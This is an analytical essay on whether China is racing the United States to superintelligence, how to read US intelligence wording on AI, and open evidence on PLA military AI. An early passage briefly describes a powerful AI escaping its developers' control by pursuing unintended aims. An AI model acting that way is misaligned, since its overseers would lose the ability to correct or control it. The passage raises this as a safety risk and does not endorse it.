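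Nuclear weapons make domination much harder. A country with inferior AI could still destroy its opponent's cities if enough of its weapons survived a first strike. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum discuss how AI could weaken this deterrent by locating submarines and missiles or by disabling the systems that command them. An attacker would have to be extremely confident that it had found nearly all of the weapons. But a country that feared losing its deterrent might go on higher alert or strike first, so a lead in AI could cause a war without making the leader safe.

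Whoever gets there first may also lose control of the system. An AI powerful enough to defeat another country's armed forces would be dangerous to its own developers if it pursued aims they hadn't intended. Faster development makes this harder to prevent. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum point out that if development runs twice as fast, researchers have half as long to study each generation of models before the next replaces it. With the fivefold speed-up in the example, they would have a fifth of the time, although AI might do some of the safety research.

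CNAS's *Superpowers and AGI* (2026) takes a position between the view that AGI would automatically make a country dominant and the view that it would make little difference. It assumes that AGI is imminent or already exists and considers what would follow, so it is "informed speculation", as it acknowledges, rather than a forecast. It argues that to gain power from AGI, a country would have to use it for specific valuable tasks at a lower cost than the alternatives, which might not always be possible. For example, an AGI that could run a port would add little to national power if the port already ran well and the AGI cost more than its staff.

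The report identifies five ways AGI could change the balance between the two countries. It could raise economic growth and productive capacity, give one side more influence over the world's information, create new military capabilities, escape human control, or have political effects through these other changes. These changes need not all favour the same country. The United States might gain militarily while job losses caused political turmoil there, and the report recommends programmes to cushion such effects.

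CNAS also considers what governments might do when both countries are pursuing AGI, when one is about to reach it, when only one has it and when both have it. A lead matters most when only one country has AGI, and the report advises Washington to prepare to reverse-engineer or steal the technology if China gets there first. China could do the same if the United States gets there first. The report also warns that AGI might emerge gradually or out of sight, so a government might not know until later that its rival had it.

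## Whether the rival is trying to build superintelligence

A country with enough chips, skill and money to reach superintelligence might use them for something else. The strong claim about China assumes that its government, or a company the government backs or tolerates, is trying to build superintelligence. Outsiders can't observe that aim directly, so they infer it from plans, budgets, speeches and company announcements, some of which are much better evidence than others.

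### Ranking the evidence

A statement is good evidence of an aim if people without the aim would be unlikely to make it. Suppose an observer thinks there is a 20% chance that China is racing to build superintelligence, or odds of 1 to 4. A Chinese chief executive then declares superintelligence his company's goal. The chance of such a declaration might be 90% if China were racing and 60% if it weren't, because the word also attracts investors and engineers. The declaration therefore multiplies the odds by 0.9/0.6, or 1.5, which raises the probability only to 27%.

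Suppose instead that the government took hundreds of thousands of chips from paying customers for a single training run. Say this had a 30% chance of happening if China were racing and a 2% chance otherwise. Seeing it would then multiply the odds that China is racing by 15 and raise the probability to 79%. The numbers are invented, but the example shows why costly commitments deserve more weight than any words. Binding plans and budgets come next, because officials' careers and funding depend on them, followed by leaders' speeches and then company slogans.

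Chinese Five-Year Plans shape budgets and officials' incentives for years, according to the newsletter analysis *AI Safety in the 15th Five-Year Plan* (aisafetychina, 2026). But they are less binding than their name suggests. In 2006 the government replaced the Chinese word for "plan", *jihua*, with *guihua*, which the Tony Blair Institute's *What to Expect From China's New Five-Year Plan* interprets as a move from prescription to guidance. A numerical target in such a plan therefore means more than a general phrase.

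### The 2017 plan and the date 2030

The 2030 date comes from the New Generation Artificial Intelligence Development Plan, which China's cabinet, the State Council, released on 20 July 2017. The plan called for China's AI to be in step with advanced world levels by 2020 and for some of its technologies to lead the world by 2025. By 2030, according to DigiChina's *Full Translation* (2017), China's "theories, technologies, and applications should achieve world-leading levels", making the country the world's primary centre of AI innovation. China Justice Observer's *Development Plan for the New-Generation Artificial Intelligence* (2017) summarises the 2030 goal more loosely, saying that Chinese AI will "generally be world-leading".

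Several countries can be at a world-leading level at once, so parity with the United States might satisfy that part of the goal, but only one country can be the primary centre. The goal doesn't name the United States. When the American agencies write about displacing it, they are stating what the Chinese text implies.

Much of the 2017 plan's goal is industrial. The State Council wanted the core AI industry to exceed 1 trillion yuan by 2030 and related industries to exceed 10 trillion, compared with 150 billion and 1 trillion in 2020. aisafetychina reports that in March 2026 Zheng Shanjie, who heads the state planning commission, was still citing a projection of over 10 trillion yuan in AI-related output by 2030. The plan also mentions a "first-mover advantage" and breakthroughs in brain-inspired and autonomous intelligence, so its aims were not only industrial. But none of its goals for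 2030 is to build a machine that surpasses people at nearly everything.

In 2017, the plan ranked China second in the world in AI papers and patents, and claimed a world lead in speech and image recognition. It also acknowledged a gap with developed countries, including a lack of major original results in basic theory, core algorithms and high-end chips.

### From AI Plus to the new Five-Year Plan

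The checkable targets in the State Council's "AI Plus" policy of August 2025 are for adoption. New smart devices and AI agents should reach a penetration rate above 70% by 2027 and above 90% by 2030, according to *Opinions of the State Council on Deepening the Implementation* (2025), a translation by Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET). The policy also encourages universities to count contributions to open-source AI towards students' course credits. A government that expected the first superintelligence to decide who rules the world would have good reason to keep its best methods secret, although a country that was behind might publish freely until it had something worth hiding.

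China's legislature approved the 15th Five-Year Plan, for 2026 to 2030, in March 2026. A passage about agents, robots and other AI technologies includes a promise to encourage innovation "while actively exploring pathways towards general AI", in Euclera's translation, *15th Five-Year Plan*. aisafetychina translates the term as "AGI" and calls this the term's first appearance in a major national policy document since a brief mention at a Politburo study session in 2023.

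As Luong explained, the Chinese term doesn't necessarily mean human-level AI. In the forum discussion *China declares AGI development to be a part of 5 year plan*, one participant says Chinese AI plans have contained the phrase since 2017 and that "general-purpose artificial intelligence" is a better translation. Another replies that a Five-Year Plan carries more weight than the 2017 document because it usually affects the criteria for promotion. Even if "AGI" is the right translation, the sentence in the plan sets no date or number. In the same chapter, the planners call for feasibility studies on building ultra-large computing clusters. A government in a hurry to reach superintelligence would probably be past feasibility studies, although Chinese companies could build such clusters without waiting for the studies.

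The plan gives AI Plus a separate box, covering science, industry, consumption, welfare, government and international cooperation. *China's Next Technology Push*, from the German Marshall Fund, a think tank, concludes that Beijing is prioritising broad deployment "rather than focusing exclusively on frontier innovation". This does not rule out frontier work, because a country can put adoption first and still pursue it.

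The strongest language in the plan is a promise of "extraordinary measures". MIT FutureTech's *China intensifies push to become world leader in tech and AI* (2026) links this promise to global leadership in AI, quantum technology and other fields. Chan links it to breaking through American export controls, especially on semiconductors, which fits the spending better. He describes China's chip programme as "Manhattan Project-like" and says that robots and other physical AI are a key target of a new $138 billion state venture capital fund. The spending on chips doesn't show whether China wants superintelligence, because it would also need chips for factories. The emphasis on robots fits an industrial aim somewhat better than an attempt to build superintelligence.

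Beijing's treatment of its own AI companies is more revealing. The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission's *China Bulletin* (2026) noted in April that Chinese leaders pressure laboratories more over using domestic hardware than over how they train models. Beijing also restricts imports of Nvidia's H200, although Chinese developers prefer Nvidia's chips. These choices slow down the companies most likely to build AGI, which is good evidence that reaching it first is not the government's top priority now. But planners who expected the race to last well beyond 2030 could make the same choices, accepting a slower start to get chips that Washington can't cut off.

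### What Chinese companies say they want

Some Chinese companies say openly that they aim to build AGI. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, told a Chinese interviewer in July 2024 that AGI was the company's destination. Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, called it his company's main objective in February 2025, and that September he presented superintelligence as the eventual goal. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, 2025) lists Alibaba with Meta among the established companies explicitly aiming at superintelligence. However, the source it cites for Alibaba is a Bloomberg headline about Wu's AGI remark, which supports only the weaker claim that Alibaba is aiming at AGI.

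Alibaba has backed its statements with a plan to invest about $18 billion a year, though Microsoft alone spent about $80 billion in 2025, according to Chan. The spending doesn't show whether Alibaba is trying to build AGI, because the data centres that would train an AGI can also serve ordinary cloud customers.

American executives talk the same way. Sam Altman wrote that OpenAI was beginning to turn its aim beyond AGI to "superintelligence in the true sense of the word". Most people would treat that as OpenAI's ambition and look for other evidence of the American government's. The same reasoning mostly applies to Chinese companies, but their government has more power to redirect them, so its tolerance of their plans is some evidence of its own aims. It is only weak evidence while those plans also produce useful commercial models.

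### The case that China is not racing

Chan told Congress that Chinese policymakers want to use AI as a general-purpose technology to strengthen many industries, and that most of China's AI industry shares their priorities. He acknowledged that DeepSeek and Alibaba talk about AGI, but said the industry as a whole focuses more on efficient models, adoption and machines that act in the physical world. The targets in AI Plus support his account.

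Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, agree that China isn't obviously trying to beat the United States to superintelligence, "at any rate in public". They point out that the secrecy and technology controls of the nuclear arms race are missing. Two of the three also wrote *Against racing to AGI*, so the two papers don't independently support this reading.

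The Cambridge researcher Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh concludes in a 2026 book chapter that the story of a Chinese race to superintelligence and lasting dominance "is almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors". If he is right about who tells the story, that is a reason to ask for evidence from China, but it doesn't show that the story is false, because Americans could have invented a story that later turned out to be true. His conclusion also covers only a race that aims at dominance, and a government could want AGI badly without planning to dominate anyone.

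### The case that it is racing, or soon could be

William Hannas and colleagues at CSET have studied Chinese scientific papers and treat China's statements about general AI as sincere. They argue that Chinese institutes are pursuing AGI by routes that foreigners tend to overlook, including brain-inspired research and AI that learns through contact with the physical world. Official documents partly support this. The 2017 plan lists brain-inspired intelligence among its breakthroughs for 2030, and the AI Plus policy supports "multi-path technology exploration". If one of these routes worked, chatbot rankings might not show it in advance.

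Research papers are better evidence that scientists are working on a subject than that the government has made it a priority. American universities also study brain-inspired AI. Hannas and colleagues do show, however, that China's weak position in large-scale computing doesn't prove a lack of interest in AGI.

Companies could also race toward AGI without direction from the state. *From Riding a Wave to Full Steam Ahead* (Triolo and Goodrich, 2018) reports that Chinese technology giants were investing heavily in AI well before the government set its 2017 targets. In the new Five-Year Plan, the government promises leading enterprises more freedom to choose technical approaches and distribute funds within national research projects. Beijing could therefore end up paying for an attempt at AGI that it never adopted as a national goal, which would be enough for the strong claim.

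China might also be running a secret programme, and then its public plans would be a poor guide. Rendall and his co-authors mention the lack of secrecy, but this is weak evidence against a secret programme, because outsiders would not notice well-kept secrecy. A large computing project would be much harder to hide than a small group looking for a new algorithm. By Epoch AI's figures, a secret Chinese machine to match Colossus 2 would need over 1.1 million H100-equivalents, more than Huawei's entire expected output this year, so Chinese companies would notice the missing chips.

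Finally, China's aims could change quickly. Chan attributes its focus on efficiency and adoption partly to a shortage of chips and capital, so the focus may not outlast the shortage. Rendall and colleagues think China might feel compelled to race if the idea of a race became widely accepted. Suppose there is a 15% chance that China is racing now, and a 10% chance each year that it starts if it hasn't already. After three years, the chance that it has started is 1 − 0.85 × 0.9³, or 38%. These numbers are also invented, but if they were right, a forecast for 2030 based only on today's intentions would leave out most of the risk.

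On the public evidence, Chan is probably right about the government's present aim. The evidence that no Chinese company is seriously trying to build superintelligence is much weaker, because at least two large developers say they want AGI and the government doesn't appear to be stopping them.

### The same question asked from Beijing

Chinese analysts ask what the United States is trying to build, and some think it has pursued AGI for a decade. Lu Chuanying of Tongji University makes this case in *Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China and the U.S* (Xiao, Sun and colleagues, 2026), a collection of essays from Tsinghua University. He traces the pursuit from a 2016 Obama administration report to the July 2025 action plan and the Genesis Mission, launched that November to use frontier models in national scientific research. He calls this a "model-centric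 path", in which AGI is the ultimate goal and a few large companies do most of the work.

Lu's starting point is questionable. According to the 2016 report, long-term concerns about superintelligent AI should have little effect on current policy, so it is an odd place to begin a national drive for AGI. He seems to have read a later aim back into an earlier document, as an American might with the 2017 Chinese plan. His recent evidence is better. The title of the 2025 action plan begins *Winning the Race*, and American companies' spending is far larger than anything in China. But Washington has repeatedly loosened its controls on chip exports, which Rendall and colleagues take as a sign that it hasn't consistently behaved like a racer either.

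Lu describes China as following a "general-purpose infrastructure path", spreading computing power, data and applications through the economy. He writes that Chinese strategic documents "do not explicitly employ the concept of AGI". His essay appeared in June 2026, three months after the Five-Year Plan's phrase about general AI, so he either overlooked the phrase or doesn't think it means AGI. But he also calls China's approach a "pathway toward AGI" led by applications. His view that the two countries differ more in their approach than in their goal differs slightly from what Chan told Congress.

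In the same collection, Xiao Qian of Tsinghua complains that the language of winning dominates American policy debates, and writes that "No major power wants to fall behind". Qi Haotian, writing about military AI, says that China has repeatedly denied seeking an arms race but that neither country is willing to appear weak. Both writers take part in unofficial talks with Americans and are arguing for cooperation, so their reassurances should be given no more weight than speeches. Their admissions that China fears falling behind are more credible, because those admissions weaken the reassurances.

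Chinese officials have become more confident about their position since 2017. The researcher Meicen Sun told MIT FutureTech that five years earlier, Chinese science policymakers mainly wanted not to fall too far behind the United States. In March 2026, Premier Li Qiang said that Chinese models were leading the world's open-source ecosystem, according to aisafetychina. Li was claiming a lead in open models, where China's position is strong, not predicting who will reach superintelligence first.

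### Observations that would separate the two readings

More chip factories, better models and more executives talking about AGI would fit either reading. The following observations would help more.

| What to watch | If Beijing wants a useful tool | If Beijing is racing to superintelligence |
|---|---|---|
| Scarce chips | Companies spread them across many products and customers | The government concentrates them on one or two training projects |
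| Imports from Nvidia | Beijing restricts them to help Huawei | Beijing lets the leading laboratories buy all they can |
| "General AI" in later documents | It remains a phrase | Officials attach money, a deadline and a responsible agency |
| Ultra-large computing clusters | Studies lead to shared facilities for industry | The state builds one quickly for a frontier laboratory |
| Leading researchers | They keep publishing and launching products | Many stop doing both at about the same time |

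No single row of the table would be conclusive evidence. A company may stop publishing its models because it wants to charge for them, as American companies do. If it also withdrew its products while its use of chips kept growing, a commercial motive would be harder to believe. If a company were racing without state direction, the government might make none of the moves in the table, so observers also have to watch how much computing power the company shifts from serving paying customers to research.

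The chip decisions are the most useful evidence because Beijing gives something up whichever way it decides. If it let in the H200s waiting in Hong Kong and sent most of them to a single laboratory, that would be stronger evidence of a race than anything in the Five-Year Plan.

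## Reading an official intelligence assessment

Someone who claims that China will overtake the United States in AI can cite official support from American intelligence agencies, which wrote in March 2026 that China "aims to displace the U.S. as the global AI leader by 2030". China's own plans suggest that this statement is roughly true. Its usefulness for forecasting depends on its exact wording, which American analysts choose under published rules.

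### Words that stand for percentages

Analysts in all the American intelligence agencies work under Intelligence Community Directive 203, issued by the Office of the Director of National Intelligence. The current version, *Analytic Standards* (2015), gives them two sets of words for seven ranges of probability.

| Words | Alternative words | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| almost no chance | remote | 1–5% |
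| very unlikely | highly improbable | 5–20% |
| unlikely | improbable | 20–45% |
| roughly even chance | roughly even odds | 45–55% |
| likely | probable, probably | 55–80% |
| very likely | highly probable | 80–95% |
| almost certain, almost certainly | nearly certain | 95–99% |

In these assessments, "likely" and "probably" mean the same thing, even if one sounds stronger. "Unlikely" is easier to misread. If analysts call ten unrelated events unlikely, meaning a 40% chance each time, about four of them should happen even if the analysts made no mistake.

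"May", "could" and "has the potential to" aren't on the scale. For example, the U.S. Intelligence Community writes in its 2026 threat assessment that Iran had developed space rockets it "could use" to develop an intercontinental missile by 2035 if it decided to. That is a judgement about Iran's abilities, with no estimate of what Iran would decide. A statement that China "could" lead in AI by 2030 would also give no probability, and it wouldn't be proved wrong if China didn't lead by then.

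Analysts may not follow the scale very closely. A former practitioner writing in The Cipher Brief, a national security publication, says that of the thousands of assessments he wrote and edited, only "a tiny percentage" used the directive's framework. He says analysts write "likely" because it works better than a specific percentage. His experience may not be typical, and a report to Congress presumably gets more editing than an email to an official. Still, it is safer to read the percentages as what the words are meant to convey than as calculated probabilities.

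### Why confidence is separate from probability

Analytic confidence is how good the analysts think their evidence and reasoning are. ODNI doesn't allow them to put a confidence level, such as "high confidence", in the same sentence as a probability, because readers confuse the two.

Suppose two analysts each estimate a 70% chance that a new data centre serves the Chinese armed forces. One has photographs, purchase records and intercepted messages, while the other has a single informant. The first should report higher confidence, even though both give the same probability.

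The difference matters when new evidence arrives, because even a little could easily change a low-confidence estimate. In a simplified example, one analyst bases an estimate of 70% on 7 out of 10 similar cases, and another bases the same estimate on 70 out of 100. If the next three cases all go the other way, the first estimate falls to 54% (7 out of 13), while the second falls only to 68% (70 out of 103).

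Confidence is different from likelihood, so "low confidence" doesn't mean "unlikely" and "high confidence" doesn't mean "almost certain". For example, an analyst can be highly confident that a tossed coin has an even chance of landing heads. But the two are related, since an analyst with poor evidence would have trouble justifying "almost certainly".

ODNI doesn't define high, moderate or low confidence in the directive, and the agencies have used different criteria. In 1976 the DIA experimented with printing percentages for the probability of a judgement and letters for confidence in the sources, but later stopped. Officials give no confidence levels in the passages on AI discussed below, so readers can't tell whether the sentence about 2030 rests on secret sources or on a public Chinese plan.

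### The sentence about 2030

One way to find out what an official sentence means is to ask what would prove it wrong. The agencies' sentence would be wrong if Beijing had no such aim, or had a much later date in mind. It will have been correct whether American or Chinese models lead in 2031, because it describes an aim, which a country can miss. So if China does lead by then, the agencies won't be able to say that they predicted it.

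The sentence gives no probability of success and doesn't define "leader". The next sentence is about adoption at scale, so the agencies may have meant more than having the best model. Their pages on AI don't mention AGI or superintelligence.

The lack of a forecast does not mean that the agencies think China will fail. ODNI tells analysts not to avoid difficult judgements just to reduce the risk of being wrong, so one might expect the agencies to include a forecast if they had one. But they may have put it in a classified version, disagreed about it, or decided that nobody could know.

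The surrounding text gives sceptics somewhat more support. Immediately before the sentence about China, the agencies write that the "leading position of the U.S. in AI innovation" is driving other powers to build competitive AI industries. Eight pages later, in the overview of China, they say Beijing is speeding up efforts to depend less on the United States for semiconductors and AI, so in their view China still depended on the United States for both in March 2026. But they also write that other powers' "robust progress" is challenging American advantages.

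The assessment mainly covers the next year, but the agencies also include cases where early attention could prevent something worse later. The 2030 date therefore falls within its scope, though most of the analysis around it concerns 2026 and early 2027.

The agencies used information up to 14 March 2026, and ODNI announced the assessment four days later in *DNI Gabbard Releases 2026 Annual Threat Assessment of the U.S. Intelligence Community* (2026). DeepSeek V4 Pro, GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3 came out after the cut-off, as did GPT-5.5 and Claude Fable 5. These releases hardly affect the statement about China's aim, since governments rarely change a goal like this within months. But a single release can make the statement that the United States leads out of date, so anyone who relies on it in December should check it against newer tests.

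### How the wording changed from 2025

The agencies had gone into more detail a year earlier, when ODNI (2025) wrote that China "almost certainly" had a national strategy to replace the United States as "the world's most influential AI power" by 2030.

"Almost certainly" modifies the verb "has". The agencies put the chance that China had such a strategy at 95 to 99%, but they did not publish an estimate of the chance that it would work. A hurried reader could easily conclude that American intelligence was at least 95% sure of a Chinese victory. Suppose the strategy has a 97% chance of existing and, if it exists, a 20% chance of succeeding, a figure invented for illustration. China would then have about a 19% chance of displacing the United States through it.

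China published its strategy in 2017, but the agencies hedged because they were inferring the part about displacing the United States. In 2026 they dropped the hedge and wrote that China "aims" to do this. Taken literally, the change raises their certainty by a few percentage points at most, and it could have come from an editor shortening the sentence.

The agencies also replaced "most influential AI power" with "global AI leader". The new phrase may describe a more demanding goal, because a country could become the most influential by exporting cheap models that were slightly behind the best. The agencies don't explain the change, so it would be unwise to base an argument on it.

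Several judgements from 2025 are missing from the 2026 pages on AI:

- Chinese companies were already world leaders in voice and image recognition, video analytics and mass surveillance.
- The PLA "probably" planned to use large language models, the kind behind chatbots, to create fake news, imitate people and enable attack networks.
- China would have difficulty producing advanced chips in high volume and quality without extreme ultraviolet lithography tools.

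Under ODNI's rules, agencies should point out when they change a judgement in a recurring report, but they needn't repeat one that stays the same. If they followed the rules, all three judgements still stood in 2026. But the agencies also moved their discussion of AI from a chapter about China in 2025 to one about technology in general in 2026, where details about the PLA would have fitted less well. Defense One noticed another difference. In 2025 the agencies were more concerned about Russia's use of AI on the battlefield, particularly against drones, than about its deepfakes.

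Someone worried about the PLA who reads only the newer edition would miss the judgement about language models, and a sceptic who does the same would miss the one about chips. Either can still quote the 2025 edition if they give its date.

### The DIA director and the Pentagon

In April 2026 Adams, the DIA director, told a House subcommittee that AI "almost certainly will be the most influential technology for future warfare". Unlike the sentence about 2030, this is a forecast, and "almost certainly" applies directly to the outcome. But the forecast is about a technology and could come true whichever country leads.

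The reason Adams gives doesn't fully support his conclusion. He says that AI "has the potential to enhance every aspect of military power", but a technology with that potential might still matter less in practice than cheap missiles. He may have had better evidence that he couldn't publish. His forecast would also be hard to score, because he doesn't say how to measure influence or when. The closest he comes to setting a deadline is saying that he expects the character of warfare to change significantly over the next 20 years.

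Adams's comments on chips are more useful for judging whether China will overtake. He says that the United States and its allies maintain a technological advantage in designing and manufacturing microelectronics, and that export controls "are slowing" China's efforts, but he doesn't say by how much. He adds that China has used less efficient techniques and loopholes in the rules "to close the technology gap". He must mean that China used them to try to close the gap, or that it has closed part of it, since he has just said that the advantage remains.

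These statements describe the present, so they don't rule out a Chinese lead in 2030. They are also about chips, and Chinese models have stayed much closer to American ones than Chinese chips have.

ODNI requires analysts to distinguish what their sources report from what they assume. Adams does this clearly when he says the war with Iran is almost certainly hampering Iranian support for the Huthi movement in Yemen, "but we assume it continues in at least some capacity". A reader who disagrees can see which claim to question. In his passage on AI he labels no assumptions, although his forecast seems to need at least one, such as that armed forces will manage to turn AI's potential into working systems.

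The Pentagon's December 2025 report to Congress seems to have had no successor by early December 2026. According to DefenseScoop's *New Pentagon report on China’s military notes Beijing’s progress on LLMs* (2025), the Pentagon stated that Beijing had been catching up with the United States in generative AI. That does not show how large the gap is, since a country is catching up whether its lag shrinks from 14 months to seven or from two months to one. The report's chapters on Chinese military capabilities mainly describe 2024, so readers should also check which year any statement about AI refers to.

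Erickson (2025) points out in *Department of War Just Released 2025 China Military Power Report* that the Pentagon concentrated on new developments and didn't repeat earlier years' analysis. The absence of an older judgement about AI from the 2025 edition is therefore poor evidence that officials abandoned it.

The tone changed too. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) noted that recent editions had emphasised the looming challenge of China's military build-up, whereas this one highlighted President Trump's efforts to stabilise relations. But officials still described a "massive nuclear expansion". The judgements themselves don't establish that the Pentagon had become less worried about Chinese weapons, though someone who judged only by the tone might think so.

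### What a forecast looks like

The same officials do make forecasts on other subjects. The table compares some of these with what they wrote about AI.

| Statement | Source | Stated probability | Date |
|---|---|---|---|
| China aims to displace the United States as AI leader | U.S. Intelligence Community | None for success | 2030, as part of the aim |
| Beijing will keep seeking conditions for unification with Taiwan short of conflict | U.S. Intelligence Community | "Probably" (55–80%) | 2026 |
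| China, Russia and North Korea will keep enhancing their missiles and anti-satellite capabilities | U.S. Intelligence Community | "Almost certainly" (95–99%) | Next five years |
| Missiles that threaten the American homeland will number more than 16,000 | U.S. Intelligence Community | None | 2035 |
| China will have more than 1,000 operational nuclear warheads | Adams | None | 2030 |
| A quantum computer that can break encryption is at least a decade away | Adams | "Probably" (55–80%) | About 2036 |

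The missile forecast is easy to check because it includes a starting figure of more than 3,000. Reaching 16,000 by 2035 requires growth of about 20% a year, so an observer can see in 2028 or 2029 whether the number is on course. The agencies give neither a starting measurement nor a path for AI leadership.

Outsiders can check Adams's warhead forecast against the Pentagon's figures. The Philadelphia Inquirer reports that the Pentagon put China's stockpile in the low 600s and said production had slowed from about 100 additional warheads a year. To pass 1,000 in 2030, China would have to add roughly 75 to 95 a year, so Adams seems to expect production to stay near its earlier pace or return to it. This doesn't make him wrong, but it shows what would have to happen for his forecast to come true.

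A government that dropped the word "probably" from the quantum forecast and heard only "not for ten years" would be ignoring a substantial risk. If there is a 55 to 80% chance that such a computer is at least a decade away, there is a 20 to 45% chance that somebody builds one sooner.

A highly probable prediction can also be an undemanding one. The agencies are almost certain that three countries will keep improving their missiles, as they were already doing. A forecast that China will take the lead in AI predicts a change, so nobody should expect similar certainty, even from analysts who think it quite likely.

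The pages on Taiwan are probably the best model for what the agencies could have written about AI. The agencies assess that Chinese leaders "do not currently plan to execute an invasion of Taiwan in 2027". They list what Beijing will consider, including the PLA's readiness, politics in Taiwan and whether the United States would intervene, and report that Chinese officials see a high risk of failure. Readers learn what the aim depends on and, from the word "currently", that it could change, although they aren't given a probability of invasion. On AI leadership, the agencies state China's aim and some of its strengths but don't discuss whether China might fail.

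### How the sentence reached the headlines

News outlets retold the 2025 sentence differently. The news site Nukta quoted it in full. The Edge Malaysia's *China poses biggest military, cyber threat to US, intel chiefs say* (2025) reported that Beijing "seeks to displace the US as the top AI power by 2030", which omits "almost certainly" and "strategy" but still describes what China wants. The Asia Business Daily's *US Intelligence Agencies* weakened the claim. Its headline continued with "Possibility of AI National Strategy Development", which suggests that a strategy might be under development, although the agencies were at least 95% sure that one already existed.

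The first changes in 2026 came from the Director of National Intelligence, Tulsi Gabbard, who presented the written assessment to the House Intelligence Committee the day after it came out. In *DNI Gabbard Opening Statement as Delivered to HPSCI* (2026), she said the agencies assess that China is "the most capable competitor in this field" and aims to displace the United States by 2030. She left out the preceding sentence about America's leading position, so listeners had to infer that position from the word "displace".

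Lokmat Times' *China eyes AI dominance, Taiwan leverage* (2026), a report from the news agency IANS, opened by saying that China was "seeking to overtake the US". The headline of New Kerala's *China Aims for AI Supremacy by 2030, Builds Military for Taiwan Option* went further, using "supremacy" where Gabbard had said "leader". "Supremacy" and "dominance" suggest that nobody else comes close, but a country can be the leader by one point on a benchmark.

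A commentary in The Cipher Brief then said the document "concluded" that Beijing is the most capable competitor "in this field". The last three words are from Gabbard's speech; the agencies wrote "in the AI space". The meaning is the same, but the slip shows how people can attribute words from a speech to a document when quoting them.

An official's spoken summary can differ from the written assessment in ways that matter. The agencies wrote about rockets that Iran could use to develop an intercontinental missile by 2035, while Gabbard said Iran could use the technology to "begin to develop" one before 2035. Starting work on a missile is very different from finishing one, so it is worth checking the written text before relying on an official's summary.

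These journalists all described an intention, using the words "seeks", "seeking", "eyes" and "aims", and none of them turned it into a forecast. The main things they changed were how certain the agencies sounded and how large a lead China wanted. A speaker who cites this coverage as proof that American intelligence expects China to win is adding a forecast that the coverage doesn't contain.

### Disagreement between agencies, and secrets

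A joint assessment can hide disagreement between agencies. ODNI requires analysts to tell the officials they write for about significant differences, but a short public summary may leave them out. When a summary does include a difference, it usually names an agency. In the 2025 edition, ODNI reported that the CIA considered a research-related origin of COVID-19 more likely than a natural one. That sentence names only the CIA, so a careful reader wouldn't quote it as the view of all the agencies.

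The agencies name no dissenter in the 2026 pages on AI, but this is weak evidence that they agree about China's prospects, because the pages contain no judgement of those prospects. The agencies do say that China has an aim close to one it has published, and agreeing on that shouldn't have been difficult.

The foreword to ODNI's *Annual Threat Assessment* (2025) describes the report as the agencies' "official coordinated evaluation", meaning that they worked out the text together. The 2026 foreword omits "coordinated", but this probably doesn't mean that the agencies stopped coordinating, because the foreword also says that the National Intelligence Council worked with all of them.

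Intelligence agencies' judgments about a rival's hidden intentions or programmes deserve more weight than their judgments about the gap between published models. Anyone can test a model that a Chinese company has published, and large data centres show up in satellite photographs and purchase records, so outside researchers may know nearly as much about these as the agencies do. A private decision by Chinese leaders to race for superintelligence, or a small military laboratory, might leave no public trace. Secret evidence is more useful there, but the public text of an assessment rarely shows whether the agencies used it for a particular sentence.

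### A checklist

These questions apply to any official assessment that someone cites in support of a claim about AI.

1. **Is it an aim or a forecast?** Look at the verb. "Aims", "seeks" and "plans" report an intention, "will" makes a forecast, and "could" describes an ability or a possibility.

2. **What is the probability, and of what?** Find the word that the probability belongs to. "Almost certainly has a strategy" and "has a strategy that will almost certainly work" are very different claims. If the authors give no probability, a speaker who supplies one should say where it comes from.

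3. **How confident are the analysts?** If they don't say, look for public evidence that would support the same judgement. A judgement that nobody outside government can check deserves a wider margin of error.

4. **What period does it cover?** Compare the date in the claim with the period that the authors set out to assess. A date several years beyond it may come from the rival's own plans.

5. **When did the information stop?** Use the cut-off date, which can be much earlier than publication, and list what has happened since. For a statement about the best model, a few months can be enough to make it wrong.

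6. **Did any agency disagree?** Look for a judgement attributed to a single agency. If the public text mentions no disagreement, don't assume that there was none.

7. **What might secrecy have removed?** Ask whether secret evidence could settle this particular question. It might reveal a hidden programme, but it can't contain the outcome of a race that nobody has finished.

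## What the evidence on military AI programmes shows

Most of what outsiders know about Chinese military AI comes from public documents and hardware that China has chosen to display. A military AI system usually begins as an idea in a doctrine or a research paper. The armed forces then ask companies to build it, sign a contract, test a prototype and train units to use it. Evidence from an early stage can't prove that a system has reached a later one, though people often use it that way.

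### Doctrine, papers and patents

The PLA calls its adoption of AI and related technologies "intelligentisation". *China's Military AI Roadblocks* (Bresnick, 2024) reports that Xi Jinping told the PLA in 2017 to speed this up, and that a general formerly of the Central Military Commission, which runs the armed forces, called intelligentisation a "rare opportunity" to overtake competitors. But the PLA hadn't published official guidance on how it would fight an intelligentised war, and Bresnick thinks the definitions are vague on purpose.

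Some doctrine is more specific, such as the plan that *China's Military AI Wish List* (Probasco, Bresnick and McFaul, 2026) describes for paralysing an enemy by striking its communications, sensors and command systems, with AI helping to find the weak points. Doctrine of this kind is a good guide to what the PLA will try to buy, but not to what it already has. In an earlier study of 58 articles by Chinese officers, engineers and academics, CSET called high-level plans "poor indicators of AI development in practice".

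Research papers are closer to the practical work. In January 2024, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University showed how AI could run automated "kill webs", which deploy weapons and adjust to changes during a battle at sea. *China Is Using the Private Sector to Advance Military AI* (Chin, 2025) reports that six days later the Chinese military announced that the university had won a contract to put the idea into practice. It was the university's seventh public defence contract for AI since the start of 2023, and it won seven more by the end of 2024. The paper and the contract are good evidence that the Chinese military wants a kill web and has paid someone to work on it, but they don't show whether the university managed to build one.

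Patents are weaker evidence because an applicant has to describe an invention but doesn't have to show that an army could use it. Universities and companies also file patents for prestige, so the number of patents can rise without any new weapon. The most sensitive inventions may never appear in a public register, so a military can also have new weapons that patent counts don't reflect.

### What the PLA has asked for

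The most detailed open evidence is a set of more than 9,000 AI-related requests for proposals, in which the PLA described what it wanted and invited companies to bid. The requests were published in 2023 and 2024. Probasco and her co-authors, all at CSET, used keywords and a language model to pick them out of a larger set of procurement documents. The model also translated the requests, and the researchers then read a large subset themselves. They concentrated on command, communications, cyber operations, surveillance and targeting, and left most requests about robots, vehicles and chips for later studies.

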